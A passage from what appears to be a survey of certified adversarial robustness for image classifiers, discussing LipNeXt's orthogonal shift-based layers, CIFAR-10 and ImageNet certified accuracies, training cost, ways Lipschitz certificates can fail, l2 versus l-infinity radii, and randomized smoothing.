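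These updates work for square matrices but not for convolution kernels, so LipNeXt has no convolutions. Its matrices mix the channels at each position of the image, and a fixed shift moves information between positions. The shift moves a different sixteenth of the channels by one position in each of four directions and leaves the other three quarters in place.

Hu and colleagues prove that a filter that acts on each channel separately and wraps around at the edges preserves all lengths only if it has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts its input and may flip its sign. A filter that averages two neighbours does not preserve all lengths, because it turns the pattern 1, −1, 1, −1 into zeros.

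A LipNeXt block computes RᵀS(Rx), where R is orthogonal and S is the shift. It then applies a second orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. The block has no explicit skip connection, but RᵀSR equals I + Rᵀ(S − I)R, so the first step is a LiResNet-style linear residual block with a norm of exactly 1. Removing the shift lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 53.6%, while shifting every channel gave 67.4%.

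### Certified accuracy

The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies from Hu and colleagues. AOL is an older design that keeps its layers nearly orthogonal. The last two rows are for models also trained on synthetic images from a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
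| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, synthetic data | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, synthetic data | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

LipNeXt's advantage over a BRONet of about the same size is small at 36/255 and grows to 3.4 points at 108/255. Making LipNeXt four times as large raises clean accuracy but lowers certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset. Synthetic images help more than size, adding almost eight points to BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 and 12 at 108/255. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about five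 points of certified accuracy, so further gains from data would soon require enormous numbers of images.

For ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radii of 36/255 and 1. They measured training speed on one machine with eight H100 graphics cards. The two-billion-parameter network needed two machines, so its time is converted to the equivalent for one. None of the networks in this table used synthetic images.

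| Network | Parameters | Minutes per epoch | Clean, 36/255 | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | under 100 million | 5.3 | 45.6% | 35.0% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 10.5 | 49.3% | 37.6% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 8.9 | 55.9% | 40.3% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 17.8 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 22.4% |

The eight-point gain at radius 1 is large, but LiResNet is the only earlier network in that comparison. The gain at 36/255 depends on which earlier network is used for comparison. With synthetic images, BRONet reached 40.7%, only half a point below a LipNeXt more than 20 times its size.

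Even with an exact Lipschitz bound of 1 for every layer, LipNeXt gained more from width than from depth. On 400 of the ImageNet classes at radius 1, widening a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Deepening a 2,048-channel network from 32 to 128 layers raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%. The paper also lists 28.9% for the 128-layer network without explaining the difference, but both figures are below the 30.0% of the 32-layer, 4,096-channel network, which has the same number of parameters.

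### Training time compared with standard training

The one-billion-parameter LipNeXt takes 8.9 minutes per epoch on eight H100s, or about 15 hours per 100 epochs. That is 1.7 times as long as LiResNet, which has less than a tenth of the parameters.

Part of the advantage comes from the number format. LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that H100 cards process much faster than 32-bit numbers. Hu and colleagues had to train LiResNet in 32 bits because it sometimes overflowed in bfloat16, and BRONet's complex numbers take even more memory and computation. The training times therefore reflect each complete training system and don't show how much time the orthogonal updates alone take.

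It is unclear how much slower all this is than standard training, because Hu and colleagues did not time an unconstrained network of the same size and the survey contains no measured ratio. For speed, the survey refers readers to *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024), which compares layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1 by memory use, training speed and certified accuracy.

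Counting operations gives a rough estimate of LipNeXt's training overhead. Suppose a batch has 1,024 images, each with 16 × 16 positions in the network, and the matrices have 4,096 rows and columns. The forward and backward passes multiply each matrix by about 262,000 vectors three times. Five extra multiplications of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices would add less than 3% to that. The true overhead depends on the actual batch and image sizes and on the decomposition after each epoch, but it could still be far below the factor of two or three for interval training. If so, the main drawback of the constraint is lower clean accuracy rather than longer training.

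### Where the guarantee can fail

A certificate is reliable only if L is not underestimated. Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large. For example, if a matrix multiplies two coordinates by 1 and 0.9, and the iteration starts with equal weight on both, the first estimate is 0.95. With this error in each of twelve blocks, the product of the estimates would be 0.54 instead of 1, and the certifier would claim almost twice the true radius. More iterations shrink the error but never make the estimate an upper bound. Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above.

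A formal check of the original GloRo program found exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance. LipNeXt doesn't need power iteration, but its low-precision arithmetic raises a similar problem. Numbers in bfloat16 have only two or three significant decimal digits, so a matrix stored this way is only approximately orthogonal. Brau and colleagues warn that whether the Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic used throughout training. GPUPoly rounds outward at each step to cover such errors, and LipNeXt would need to account for them with similar care for its certificates to count as strict proofs.

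The approach also doesn't yet extend to transformers. Their attention layers multiply the input by itself, so no finite Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs. Researchers have built modified attention layers with a finite Lipschitz constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Why the radii do not compare with ℓ∞ results

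The radius of 36/255 here limits the total distance from the original image, while the 8/255 in earlier sections limits the change to each pixel value separately, so the certified accuracies of 73% and 35% can't be compared directly.

If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image changes by r, the ℓ2 distance is r × √3,072, or about 55.4r. An ℓ2 ball of radius 36/255 therefore contains an ℓ∞ box of radius only about 0.65/255, which is less than one step of pixel brightness. Covering the ℓ∞ box of radius 8/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, more than 12 times 36/255. The difference grows with the number of pixels. At the common ImageNet size of 224 × 224 pixels, even an ℓ2 radius of 1 covers an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.66/255.

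Neither the ℓ∞ box at 8/255 nor the ℓ2 ball of radius 36/255 contains the other, so a network can be robust in one and not in the other. The ball lets one pixel value change by 36 steps if all the others stay the same, which exceeds the box's limit of 8 steps.

The ℓ2 ball of radius 108/255 contains the ℓ∞ box of radius 1.95/255, which is close to the 2/255 used in earlier sections. The largest CIFAR-10 LipNeXt is certified on 55.8% of the images at ℓ2 radius 108/255, so it is certified on at least 55.8% within that box. CTBench's MTL-IBP network reached 64.41% at ℓ∞ radius 2/255. This comparison is weak evidence of which method is better, because MTL-IBP trained for the ℓ∞ box, while LipNeXt also had to resist much larger changes to single pixels and used synthetic training images.

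### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing also gives ℓ2 certificates, and it works with a network of any size or design because it uses only the network's answers. A program adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the two most likely classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the certified radius is (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.64. The program can only estimate the probabilities from samples, so the certificate holds with high probability, typically at least 99.9%, and covers the majority vote, not a single answer from the network. According to Hu and colleagues, smoothing takes thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image, which is why most evaluations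 use at most 1,000 test images. At 10,000 passes each, the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would need 500 million passes, compared with 50,000 for a network with a built-in bound.
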